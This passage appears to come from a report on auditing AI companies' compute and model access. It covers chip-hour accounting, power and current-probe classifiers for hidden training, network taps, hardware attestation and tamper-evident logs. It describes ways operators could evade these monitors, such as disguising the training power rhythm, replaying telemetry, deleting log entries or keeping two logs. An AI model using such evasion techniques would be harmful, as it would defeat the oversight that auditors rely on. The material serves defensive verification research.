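Next, the auditor has to convert the declared work into chip-hours. The auditor can use the model's design and the amount of data to estimate how many arithmetic operations a training run needs. How long those operations take depends on the chips' utilisation, the share of their theoretical maximum speed that they achieve. According to Baker and colleagues, utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the quality of the software.

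There are two ways to count utilisation. Model utilisation counts each operation that the model requires once. Hardware utilisation also counts repeats, which are common in training because a chip can sometimes recalculate a result faster than it can fetch it from memory. Baker and colleagues use both measures in their three options:

| Option | Total computing | Computing explained by declared uses |
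|---|---|---|
| A. Assume that declared jobs ran efficiently | Active chip-hours | Declared operations ÷ (a chip's maximum operations per hour × model utilisation) |
| B. Estimate operations from power and other measurements | Power × operations per unit of energy, added up over time | Declared operations × (hardware utilisation ÷ model utilisation) |
| C. Match physical patterns | Active chip-hours | Chip-hours with a pattern that fits a declared job |

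Suppose a company declares a training run of 10^26 operations on chips that can each perform at most 10^15 operations per second, or 3.6 × 10^18 per hour. The run needs 55.6 million chip-hours at 50% utilisation and 69.4 million at 40%.

If the auditor assumes 40% and the company achieves 50%, the company can hide 13.9 million chip-hours inside the declared run. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues recommend a high estimate. But if the auditor assumes 50% and the company manages only 40%, an honest company has 13.9 million chip-hours it can't explain. They suggest basing the estimate on what engineers achieve in practice, and perhaps helping the company reach that level.

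Option B avoids guessing how fast the chips ran, but the auditor must know how much energy the chips use per operation. That varies with the precision of the numbers, the amount of data moving through memory, the clock speed and the temperature. The same power reading might fit one number of training operations or a different number of inference operations. The auditor also has to limit how many repeated operations the company can claim. This is easier for inference, which normally has no repeats and where the two utilisation figures are the same.

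Option C depends on workload classification, which means inferring from outside signals what a chip was doing.

A company could also defeat the comparison by overstating how much compute its declared jobs used. If an executive's secret project took a million chip-hours, someone could add those hours to the reported total for a legitimate training run. Baker and colleagues would counter this by rerunning parts of declared jobs to see whether they produce the claimed results.

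Avellar and Grunewald propose a simpler calculation for cloud providers, who would multiply the number of chips each customer uses by the chips' maximum speed, utilisation and active time. A provider that can't measure utilisation can use a default value. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that most of their methods rely to some degree on documents from the exporter or chip owner, who could falsify them.

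### A month with 500,000 chips

Suppose an AI company has 500,000 chips. In a 30-day month they supply 360 million chip-hours, and the auditor investigates only if more than 1% of those hours are unexplained.

| Use | Chip-hours | Share of the month's capacity |
|---|---:|---:|
| All chips for the whole month | 360,000,000 | 100% |
| Hidden training run on 50,000 chips for the whole month | 36,000,000 | 10% |
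| The auditor's 1% tolerance | 3,600,000 | 1% |
| Insider using 512 chips for 72 hours | 36,864 | 0.01% |
| Engineer using eight chips for two hours | 16 | 0.000004% |

The hidden training run would stand out in compute invoices and power readings, but the insider's use of 512 chips would not, even though those chips could run many copies of a model for three days. The 1% tolerance could hide the work of 5,000 chips running all month.

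Even 1% may be too strict in practice. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's report that throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day during Llama 3 training. In the earlier example, the difference between 40% and 50% utilisation is nearly 4% of the company's monthly capacity.

The auditor could detect more undeclared use by checking smaller groups of chips over shorter periods. If the insider's 512 chips belong to a cluster of 10,000, they make up about 5% of its capacity for those three days, well above the tolerance. But the auditor would need to know which declared jobs ran on which cluster and when, and that information normally comes from the company's own scheduling software. The engineer's session would still go undetected, since 16 chip-hours is less than 0.01% of what the cluster supplies in a day.

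### What a power meter at the site can detect

Baker and colleagues suggest putting an electricity meter on each server's power supply to count active chip-hours. Inspectors would also need to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators. A few standard meters can measure a whole data centre, but their readings include cooling, networking and other equipment. Heim and colleagues also point out that a chip's power use isn't simply proportional to the work it does.

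A site meter may be more useful for recognising training than for measuring it. When many chips train a model together, they alternate between intense calculation and exchanging results, which uses less power. This cycle repeats roughly once a second, and the site's power use rises and falls with it. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector that follows the cycle even as it speeds up and slows down.

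One study tested a detector on simulated power readings from a data centre that claimed to be running inference but was mainly training a model. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the detector found it in at least 96% of five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1%. The meter had to take at least two readings a second. With one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33%. Utilities' billing meters typically record usage about every 15 minutes, so the auditor would have to install a separate meter.

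Kimpson and colleagues also tried eight ways of disguising the rhythm. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle worked well. The strongest version hid the training in 73% of five-minute recordings, but the detector still caught 87% of such runs within a day, with a false alarm in roughly one honest run in a thousand. In experiments with a small language model, training disguised this way needed 93% more computing to reach the same quality.

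These results are promising for detecting the hidden run on 50,000 chips, especially if it is the only job at its site. In the simulations, the main job accounted for 90% of the AI workload's peak power, and a run that used a tenth of a larger site would presumably be harder to spot. The detector has not been tested on measurements from a real data centre. It can also mistake other regular activity, such as inference on large batches of stored questions, for training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also warns that power monitoring alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

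A conversation with a model has no such rhythm. A server that handles many users adds new requests to the group it is processing and removes finished ones, so the engineer's questions would be mixed with other people's. Meters closer to the hardware can pick up more detail. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a probe on a single chip to check the chip's declared work.

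### Matching a bill to individual calls

Businesses that pay an outside provider each time they use a model can make a much finer comparison. Acharya (2026), in *The Two-Ledger Model*, proposes matching the provider's bills with an internal record of every call. Most of these records come from a gateway, a program that passes the company's requests on to AI providers. It notes who or what made each call, which model answered and how much text it processed, but does not keep the text itself. The company then calculates, for each provider, model and billing period:

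*unmatched amount = amount billed − estimated cost of all recorded calls*

The company next looks for innocent explanations. Its price list may be out of date, a call near midnight on the last day of the billing period may fall into the next bill, or it may have paid for reserved capacity that it did not use. Acharya treats whatever remains unexplained as "shadow AI", or use outside the company's approved channels.

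In an invented example, 7.4% of a bill does not match the records. Out-of-date prices explain 1.1 percentage points, timing 0.8 and unused capacity 1.5. The remaining 4.0 points come from a team that has been buying access to a model on a company credit card.

Acharya also ran a simulation with about 110,000 calls and added unrecorded use worth up to 6.6% of the bill. The method always estimated the unrecorded share to within 0.24 percentage points. It also identified a price that the provider had set 3% too high. All the data were synthetic, and Acharya says the next step is a trial in a real company.

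Comparing invoices with access logs could in principle expose a deleted record. If an engineer uses a model hosted by an outside provider that charges per call, deleting the company's record of a call does not reduce the provider's bill.

The remaining difficulty is that a single session is too small to notice in a large bill. On a $10 million bill, an error of 0.24 percentage points is $24,000, and the engineer's session might cost $20. Separate totals for each model and day would help. If a handful of testers were the only users of an unreleased model and its daily bill was $500, a missing $20 would be 4% of the total. The auditor would know that someone had used the model, though not who. Acharya says the next version of FOCUS, a common format for technology bills, is expected to add columns identifying the person or AI agent behind a charge. It is due in December 2026.

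### Chips that cost the same when idle

Developers of the most advanced models mostly run them on chips they own or have reserved, so an extra query adds nothing to the bill for the chips.

An invoice for reserved chips may not reveal secret use, because the charge can be the same whether the chips are busy or idle that month. AI companies reserve much of their capacity well in advance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that the company's cloud commitments would weigh on its profit margins if customer demand slowed. Cloud providers charge for some machines by the second or the hour, and an insider who started one of these for a secret project would increase the bill.

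Invoices are even less useful for showing who used chips that the company owns and has already paid for. The chips' yearly depreciation doesn't depend on who used them either. Chips draw more electricity when they are working, but one more conversation adds very little to the electricity drawn by a server that is already running a model.

Fixed costs also weaken the two-ledger method. To work out what each call cost, Acharya divides the price of reserved capacity by its recorded use. If a company pays $1 million a month for reserved servers and its records show a million units of use, each unit costs $1. If someone deletes the records of 100 units, the same $1 million is spread over 999,900 units, and each now costs $1.0001. The costs of the recorded calls still add up to $1 million, so no spending is left unmatched.

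The company could instead fix the price per unit and count the rest of the $1 million as the cost of idle time. Use deleted from the logs would then look like idle time. To tell the two apart, the auditor would need an independent measurement of when the servers were busy, precise enough to detect 100 units in a million.

### What financial auditors already check

Financial auditors of AI companies already have good reason to examine computing costs. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026, more than on anything else, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites press reports of OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, in which payments to Microsoft made up about 81% of the direct cost of earning revenue.

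An auditor can compare invoices with contracts and bank payments, check that the company has recorded costs in the right year, and ask suppliers what it owes them. In one case, both the customer and the supplier have published figures. Forlini reports from Anthropic's prospectus that its agreements with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, could be worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. Hill reports that SpaceX's prospectus lists payments from Anthropic of $1.25 billion a month to use SpaceX's Colossus clusters.

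To find out how much computing Anthropic had, an auditor could start with these contracts and ask each supplier how many chips it had provided. This would be harder if the company relied more on its own data centres. Forlini describes a plan called Anthropic Direct, under which partners will provide the buildings and power and manage the sites. Anthropic has agreed to pay them $125.2 billion in rent over five years. These partners could confirm the lease and perhaps the power supply, but an auditor might still have to count the chips.

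Financial auditors mainly need to know whether the company owes the money, which doesn't depend on what the chips were doing. The exception is when a company divides its computing costs between serving customers and research, which gives the auditor reason to test the company's measure of how it used its chips. But that measure normally comes from the company's own records, and one insider's use would be too small to affect the accounts noticeably. If a chip-hour costs $3, the engineer's two hours would be worth $48, and the insider's three days on 512 chips would be worth about $111,000, or 0.002% of what Anthropic spent on computing in that quarter.

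## Could chips or sensors report what the hardware was doing?

Sensors on or near a chip can usually show whether it is training a model, but not who is using a model or what that person is asking. Network taps and signed receipts from the hardware could in principle cover a single session, but most are still designs or prototypes.

All these sources are closer to the work than an invoice or a site's power meter. They differ in who controls them.

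| Source | What it records | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip telemetry | Power draw, temperature, memory use and other readings from counters built into the chip | The company, whose software reads the counters and passes on the figures |
| Current probe | The electric current flowing into a chip | The auditor owns the probe; the company controls the building and the software on the chip |
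| Network tap | Data entering and leaving a group of servers | The auditor relies on the tap; the company can watch everything it sends out |
| Hardware attestation and signed receipts | The software loaded on a chip and, in some proposals, the jobs it ran | The chip signs, using keys that the auditor trusts because of the manufacturer |

Telemetry is the easiest to collect, because NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, has built the necessary counters into its products for years. But the readings reach the auditor through the audited company's software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, warn that a company could invent the readings, or replay old ones from permitted work while the chip did something else. Peregrine's auditors had a similar problem, because their letters to the bank went to the founder's post office box.

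### Telling training from inference

During training, a model processes some text, calculates how each of its weights contributed to its errors, and adjusts the weights. During inference it only processes the text. The error calculation takes about twice as much computing as the processing, so training uses roughly three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text. How fast the weights are adjusted depends mainly on the speed of the chip's memory, and the chip's power draw dips briefly during this step.

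Workload classification relies on such differences. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy on data that included records from an MIT computing cluster. That accuracy applies when operators cooperate. Three studies from 2026 tested what happens when an operator tries to hide the training.

#### Built-in counters

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected readings once a second from nine NVIDIA chip models, ranging from a laptop chip to large data-centre processors. Their 1,404 runs covered training, inference and unrelated work such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy.

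The classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of the half-minute recordings that contained no training. At that rate, a company using 500,000 chips only to answer customers' questions would have about 15,000 that seemed to be training at any moment. An auditor could make the classifier less sensitive, but it would then miss more real training.

Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari devised disguises for training and then retrained the classifier to recognise them. They also tested each of the 20 families of disguise on a version of the classifier whose training data excluded that family. For 15 of the families, the classifier detected at least 90% of the disguised training. Training spread over several chips was especially hard to hide. In the hardest tests, where the attacker could study an earlier version of the classifier, detection ranged from 43% to 87%.

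The study assumes that the readings are genuine. Rahman and Tajdari say that to guarantee this, a chip would need a way to read its counters that the company could not tamper with, a hardware key to sign the readings, and a check at start-up that nobody had replaced the monitoring software. They see building this hardware as the next problem to solve.

#### A probe on the power cable

An auditor's own probe does not rely on the company's software. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a coil around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200, a data-centre chip, to sense the magnetic field of the current. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI tasks. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models that were not in its training data.

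They then recorded 680 examples of disguised training. Under three of the four disguises, the classifier detected at least 99% of the training, with no examples of that disguise in its training data. Under the fourth, it detected between 48% and 88%, and at least 98% after the researchers added another test. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a company that used them would need more chips or more time.

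Gargiulo and Kulp note that an auditor using the probe needs physical access to the chips and probably has to monitor the site continuously. They tested only one chip, so they could not show that the method works on other hardware.

#### Checking a chip against its declared work

Kimpson also used a current probe on one H200, but with a method that needs no examples of forbidden work. The company declares what the chip will do, and the auditor records the current while the chip does only that. In this test, the declared work was reading prompts, generating replies and sitting idle. The monitor then looks for any departure from this reference recording.

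On the test day, Kimpson hid 188 scored episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, among ordinary inference. The monitor flagged all of them, but for 47 an alarm was already on when the episode began. The median delay for the other 141 was 3.0 seconds.

One false alarm occurred in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was busy for only about half an hour of that time, so the data are compatible with as many as six false alarms an hour while a chip generates replies. The model was also very small by current standards, with 168 million weights.

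Errors in the reference can cause two kinds of failure. If the auditor forgets to record a permitted task, the monitor usually raises an alarm whenever the chip performs it, so the auditor can see that something is wrong. Kimpson calls this a loud failure. But if the company runs training while the auditor is making the reference, the monitor can end up classifying training as normal. It then misses hidden training and raises no extra alarms.

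Kimpson therefore recommends that auditors witness the recording and make sure no training takes place during it. They should also spread it over several days, because a short reference from a single day wrongly flagged 29% of ordinary reply generation on other days. Later they can run some known training to check that the monitor reacts, though a monitor that catches obvious training may still miss training that looks more like the declared work.

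### Why the engineer would not set off an alarm

Both classifiers would be right to label the forbidden query in the test case as inference, but the auditor would learn nothing from that label. Kimpson's monitor would probably accept the query, because generating replies is declared work and a chip generates a forbidden reply in much the same way as a permitted one.

None of the three studies tried to identify who made a request, what the prompt was or what permission the person had. Rahman and Tajdari see it as an advantage that their classifier has no access to a model's weights or data, since companies would resist a monitor that exposed them. Richer signals can reveal more, and Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that reconstructed users' text from the way some models divide work among their parts. But companies would have good reason to refuse a sensor in their data centres that could recover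 prompts, and even that sensor would not show who had typed them.

Permission depends on facts outside the machine. A tester may be allowed to ask a model about viruses during an assignment but not after it ends. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from computer security. Hardware might establish that a model was searching for weaknesses in a system, but not whether the user meant to repair or exploit them.

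Workload classification would be more useful against an insider who changes a model. Training a hidden loyalty into a model requires adjusting its weights, and a sensor might detect this on a server that should only be answering questions. On a research cluster, where staff train models all day, the same signal would be very weak evidence of tampering. An alarm from Kimpson's monitor also shows only that the chip did something undeclared. In the tests, harmless non-AI work kept the alarm on almost continuously.

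A probe could also help detect an insider using chips that the company had declared idle at certain hours. The auditor would have to compare the chips' current with the idle recording alone, because Kimpson's monitor accepts both idling and inference and would not flag inference on chips that were supposed to be idle.

### Could a network tap record the missing session?

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. Taps are already common outside AI. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, used 60 devices to capture and timestamp its network traffic, and telecoms companies use taps for lawful interception.

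Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting taps on every cable that carries information between an AI data centre and the outside world. It would work in four steps:

1. The tap calculates a hash of the passing data. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data, and nobody can practically work back from it to the contents.
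2. The auditor receives only the hash. The company gets a copy of the same signal, so it can check that the tap is not leaking its secrets.
3. The company stores the data behind each hash.
4. Later, the auditor picks some hashes, and the company has to put the matching data into a sealed-off computer system. That system checks the data and reports only what the two sides have agreed to disclose.

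*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, follows one inference request through a similar system. The tap picks up the request only as part of a stream of bytes, and the sealed system reconstructs it afterwards. The company fails the check if it cannot produce data that match a hash.

This could work well in the test case. The engineer's prompt would have to cross a tapped cable to reach the server. Deleting the entry from the access log would not delete the auditor's hash, which the company could no more edit than it could edit a bank's records. If the auditor asked for all traffic to the unreleased model between midnight and six, the company would have to produce the prompt or explain why the data were missing.

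Random checks would probably miss the session. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of exposing a company that misreports 0.1% of its records, but one session in a million is far rarer. The auditor would need to target suspicious hours or have the sealed system examine everything.

The tap might also show the auditor a prompt but not who sent it, if the company's software removed the account name before the request reached the tapped cable. An engineer at a terminal inside the tapped area might avoid the tap altogether. The design depends on guards, cameras and inspections to ensure that no traffic takes another route.

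Taps deeper inside a data centre would capture too much data to keep in full. Baker and colleagues estimate that the traffic at a single internal tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds. Their design therefore keeps only random samples, which suits a search for months of undeclared training but would probably miss a short conversation.

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much to develop as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Cankaya's working paper lists open questions, including what traffic enters and leaves an AI data centre and how to install the taps securely. Both papers deal with rival governments. An auditor of an ordinary company might accept a simpler tap, because the company would be less able than a government to tamper with the equipment's supply chain.

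### What chips can sign now

Hardware attestation is further along than network taps, because companies can already buy chips that support it. It comes with confidential computing, a set of features that encrypt data while a chip is using it so that the machine's owner cannot read the data.

An NVIDIA chip contains a secret identity key. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), the chip creates another key for signing reports when it starts up and uses the identity key to certify it. The chip also calculates hashes of its own low-level software. To request a report, an auditor sends a random number, which the chip includes in its signed reply so that the company cannot pass off an old report as new. The auditor then checks the signature and compares the hashes with reference values.

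NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists what such a report can establish, such as which driver version the chip was using and whether the measurements matched the reference values. These facts describe the chip's software rather than its users.

The server's main processor can add a signed measurement of the virtual machine, the software environment in which the model server runs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the two reports together cover the whole setup, including encrypted links between several AI chips. As recently as April 2025, Petrie and colleagues wrote that confidential computing did not yet support jobs that used more than one AI chip.

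Even a report on the whole arrangement would raise no suspicion in the test case, because the engineer used approved software.

Attestation does create one record outside the company. NVIDIA runs an online service that checks attestation reports and collects each user's IP address and each chip's unique identity. An auditor might be able to ask NVIDIA which of a company's chips had used the service, and so find chips missing from the company's list. Chips that never used the service would not appear in NVIDIA's answer.

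### Receipts for individual jobs

A chip could also sign a statement about the work it had done, such as that a particular model produced a particular reply from a particular prompt. Baker and colleagues call this a workload certificate, and note that a limited version, which could serve as a starting point, has existed as open-source software since 2023.

The company could still delete a receipt, just as the engineer's helper deleted the log entry. To expose this, the chip could keep a secure count of the receipts it has issued. If the count rises by 40,000 during a night and the company hands over 39,999 receipts, the auditor knows that one is missing without needing a separate list of sessions. Baker and colleagues also suggest recording the computing time behind each receipt, so that the auditor can use compute accounting to look for a gap.

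Such a count would help auditors check whether the records are complete. But Baker and colleagues designed these certificates, like their compute accounting, for very large jobs. A model server might run for weeks as a single job, with one certificate for everything it did. An access audit would need a certificate for each session that identifies the user's account.

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a prototype that suggests how software might enforce this. Attestation covers a model service's approved software and start-up commands. Before passing an investigation report to the provider that runs it, the service issues a signed declaration of the report's contents. In a test, the report matched the declaration exactly, and the user and the provider could retrieve the same text. A company could presumably adapt the idea so that its model server had to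 sign a record of each session before answering.

Even with signed receipts from the chip, an insider who copied the weights to a machine without the required software would leave no receipt. The chip also could not check the user's identity. It would sign whatever account name the company's sign-in system supplied, and the company's own records would still determine whether that account had permission.

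#### Who and what the auditor has to trust

The auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Intel explains that NVIDIA's service compares each chip's measurements with reference values that NVIDIA itself stores. Intel offers a separate checking service, but the auditor must still trust NVIDIA because it makes the chip. NVIDIA has invested in OpenAI. Google designs many of its own AI chips, so in an audit of Google, the manufacturer's signature for those chips would come from Google itself.

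The chip's design and low-level software also have to be sound. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 weaknesses found in 2024 in confidential computing and related security features made by Intel and AMD. Software updates can fix some weaknesses, but they can't fix most flaws in the hardware itself. Replacing four million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Physical access is a further risk. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes a cheap attack that required physical access to the server and defeated the latest protections from three chipmakers. An AI company has that access in its own data centres. When it rents machines, the cloud provider controls the building, which makes the signature somewhat more trustworthy.

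### How soon could auditors use these tools?

The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Petrie and colleagues would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that could read all data and instructions entering or leaving the chip. This "guarantee processor" would sign statements about the chip's work and could also block work that broke agreed rules. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the secret signing key.

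Supporters of hardware-based verification argue that software alone cannot provide the same assurance. In IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple, who also helped write the flexHEG proposal, call purely mathematical proofs "egregiously expensive" for AI. They add that there are many cheap ways to undermine monitoring that isn't based in hardware. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their design is feasible, but expect the strongest protections to take several years. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers approaches ranging from software changes on existing chips to custom hardware.

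Cankaya is more sceptical and recommends that researchers give low priority to building complex chips that two rival states could both trust. In one experiment, researchers showed that they could sabotage a chip during manufacture in a way that was almost impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope. Baker and colleagues also think the security features of current AI chips are unlikely to be robust, but allow that they might prove secure enough.

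Much of this disagreement concerns treaties between governments that can infiltrate factories. An AI company probably cannot corrupt NVIDIA's production line, so current attestation may be good enough for an ordinary audit of which software its servers are running. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that even treaties should require hardware that reveals tampering rather than hardware that nobody can tamper with.

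The same paper rates workload classification as ready to use where the operator cooperates, but as needing more engineering where the operator may cheat. It gives a lower rating to secure meters built into chips to count the chips' calculations, because these still lack working prototypes. It cites an estimate that the meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. If work began now, that would be mid-2032 at the earliest. AI tools may shorten the design work, but companies would still have to manufacture the new chips and replace the old ones.

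## Can a log be kept so that the company cannot alter it unnoticed?

A company can keep a tamper-evident log, but outsiders can detect changes to it only if one of them holds a hash of it, a short fingerprint like the one a network tap would take of passing data. The method is inexpensive, and it would expose the helper's deletion of the engineer's entry in the test case. But it protects only what the company has recorded, so it would not reveal a session that was never logged.

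### Hash chains

In a hash chain, the company calculates each entry's hash from the entry's text and the previous entry's hash. Suppose a log has four entries, and someone later edits entry 2 to name the released model. The hashes here are invented and shorter than real ones, which are typically 32 bytes long.

| Entry | Original hash | Hash after the edit to entry 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. 01:40, tester opens the released model | 7c1 | 7c1 |
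| 2. 02:05, engineer opens the unreleased model | e40 | 19b |
| 3. 02:30, tester ends the session | 58d | f66 |
| 4. 03:10, automated test opens the released model | a26 | 0d3 |

The edit changes the hash of entry 2 and of every entry after it. An outsider who noted the last hash, a26, at 3:10 can recalculate the chain from the edited log, get 0d3 and know that someone has tampered with the log. Deleting entry 2 would also change the last hash. The culprit can't restore the old hash by adjusting the wording, because finding a second text with the same hash would take far more computing power than anyone has.

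Chains are awkward for large logs because an auditor has to work through every entry between the one being checked and the summary. Crosby and Wallach estimate in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that proving a randomly chosen entry belongs to a log of 80 million entries might take 800 MB of data.

### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, allows much shorter proofs. The company hashes each entry separately, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until only one hash is left. That hash is the root, and it summarises the whole log. With the same four entries and the same edit, the tree looks like this:

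| What the hash covers | Original hash | Hash after the edit to entry 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Entry 1 | 4b2 | 4b2 |
| Entry 2 | 91e | c75 |
| Entry 3 | 0fa | 0fa |
| Entry 4 | d38 | d38 |
| Entries 1 and 2 | 6a7 | e13 |
| Entries 3 and 4 | 25c | 25c |
| All four entries (the root) | b90 | 72f |

Suppose an auditor holds the original root, b90, and wants to check that the engineer's entry is in the log. The company sends the entry and two hashes, 4b2 and 25c. The auditor hashes the entry to get 91e, combines this with 4b2 to get 6a7, and combines that with 25c to get b90. The result matches the root, so the entry is in the log. Cryptographers call this an inclusion proof.

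Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log of four entries needs two hashes, a log of eight needs three, and a log of about a billion (2^30) needs 30. At 32 bytes each, 30 hashes take up 960 bytes, about as much as a paragraph of text. Crosby and Wallach's prototype sent somewhat more than the hashes alone, but its proof for the log of 80 million entries was only 3 KB.

A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log still contains everything in an older one. Suppose the auditor received the root 6a7 when the log had two entries, and b90 when it had four. The company sends the hash 25c, and the auditor combines it with 6a7 to get b90. The first two entries are therefore the same in both versions. If someone had edited entry 2 in the meantime, the new root would be 72f, and the company could not find a hash that combines with 6a7 to give 72f.

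Crosby and Wallach also describe a way to prove that search results are complete. An auditor could ask for every logged session with the unreleased model between midnight and six, and check that the company had not left any out. Their prototype handled 1,750 events a second on a single processor core, so speed should not be a serious obstacle to logging staff sessions.

### Why an outsider must hold the root

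Anyone with administrator access to a log can delete an entry and rebuild the hash tree. If the company has the only copy of the old root, it can give the auditor the new tree, and every proof will still verify. The auditor therefore needs roots that the company sent to an outside party when the entries were new. Sharing these roots need not expose anyone's prompts, because the roots are hashes.

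If the company sends a root once an hour, a helper may have most of an hour to delete an entry before any outsider holds a root that covers it. In Crosby and Wallach's design, the log produces a new signed summary after every event and returns it to the program that reported the event, which must immediately pass it to auditors. In the test case, that program would probably be the company's own model server, so the company's engineers could still interfere with delivery.

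A company could also keep two logs, showing its security team one that includes the engineer's session and the auditor one that does not, with valid proofs for each. The team and the auditor could discover this by comparing roots, a practice engineers call gossip when it is done routinely. If the company had signed different roots for logs of the same length, the signatures would be evidence that it had cheated. Publishing every root would also let people detect a second log.

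After the Hugging Face break-in, investigators could not rule out tampering with the agents' message board. If the board had been a tamper-evident log, with its root sent to an outsider every few minutes, investigators could have checked for changes to the messages those roots covered.

### Certificate Transparency

The best-known tamper-evident logs record website certificates. A certificate is a signed statement that links a site's address to an encryption key, and a browser checks it when opening a secure site. Browsers accept certificates from several hundred companies, called certificate authorities, and any of them can issue one for any site.

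In 2011 an intruder exploited this by breaking into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. *Black Tulip* (2012), the investigation report by the security firm Fox-IT, dates the first intrusion to 17 June and the first fraudulent certificate to 10 July. DigiNotar detected the breach on 19 July and soon believed it was contained. But someone was using a fraudulent certificate to impersonate Google, which became public only on 28 August. The victims had connected from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran.

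Fox-IT identified 531 fraudulent certificates but could not say whether there were more. DigiNotar generally kept its logs on the same servers that issued the certificates, and the intruder had full control of all eight of those servers. The investigators found signs of tampering and concluded that a lack of suspicious entries proved nothing. An auditor of an AI company would be in much the same position if the people under suspicion administered the access log.

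Less than three months after the attack became public, two Google engineers, Laurie and Langley (2011), published *Certificate Authority Transparency and Auditability*, which proposed putting certificates in public logs. They wanted to make it very difficult for an authority to issue a certificate without the site owner's knowledge. Laurie's later *Certificate Transparency* explains the resulting system, with DigiNotar as its opening example.

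An authority submits each new certificate to one or more logs built as Merkle trees. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed period. Browsers can refuse certificates that lack timestamps. Laurie favoured at least two logs per certificate, so an attacker would have to control both as well as the authority. Site owners and researchers watch the logs for certificates that should not exist.

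The tree makes it hard to remove a certificate unnoticed, but it doesn't force anyone to submit one. Authorities submit them because browsers may otherwise reject them. Someone also has to read the logs and be able to recognise a problem. *RFC 6962*, the technical standard for the system, explains that logs do not prevent certificates from being wrongly issued but let interested parties, particularly the sites named in the certificates, detect when this happens. Google can easily recognise a certificate for google.com that it never requested, but an outsider reading an AI company's access log would find it much harder to tell which sessions broke the rules.

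#### Symantec's missing certificates

In September 2015 Symantec, then a leading certificate authority, disclosed that its staff had issued test certificates for websites it did not own. One of these, for www.google.com, appeared in the public logs. Symantec's *Test Certificates Incident Final Report* (2015) describes an "exhaustive" review of more than 100,000 test certificates going back to 1995. The review found 23 that staff should not have issued, covering Google, Opera and three other organisations. According to Symantec, the 23 certificates had never left its secure test systems.

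Google then searched the public logs. Sleevi (2015), in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, reports that a few minutes' work turned up several more questionable certificates. Google shared these with other browser makers and operating-system companies on 6 October. Two days later Symantec reopened its investigation, and on 12 October it reported another 164 improper certificates for 76 domain owners. It also found 2,548 for domains that nobody had registered. (Google's post gives this figure as 2,458, apparently with two digits swapped.)

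The public logs thus showed that Symantec's own review had missed some certificates, but Symantec found nearly all the additional ones in a second search of its own records. The logs covered only part of what Symantec had issued because, at the time, most authorities that used them submitted only Extended Validation certificates, which require stricter identity checks.

Outsiders kept finding problems with Symantec's list. Wilson (2015) opened a discussion, *Symantec Test Cert Misissuance Incident*, for Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. There, Rob Stradling of Comodo, a rival authority, counted 184 certificates on the list of 164. Stradling also found copies of three certificates that had been missing from the public logs, two of which Comodo had found in scans of the web in 2011 and 2013. Symantec replied that all three were properly issued, so this seems to have been an error in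 its list rather than further misconduct.

Google responded by requiring all certificates that Symantec issued from June 2016 to support the public logs. It also wanted an outside auditor to check whether Symantec's internal logs were reasonably protected against alteration and deletion.

### Records that an outsider can open

US securities regulation relies on storage rules and named people instead of published hashes. Rule 17a-4 governs the records of broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. Until 2023, a broker-dealer that kept electronic records had to store them in a format that nobody could overwrite or erase. It also had to engage a third party who could download the records and promised in writing to help regulators get them.

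SEC (2022) relaxed both requirements, with compliance due by May 2023. A firm can still use non-erasable storage, or it can keep an audit trail that records every change and deletion, with the time and, where applicable, the person responsible. If it keeps an audit trail, it must be able to recreate the original record. One of the firm's senior executives can now make the promise to regulators in place of the third party. The SEC had proposed dropping the third party altogether but kept it as an option.

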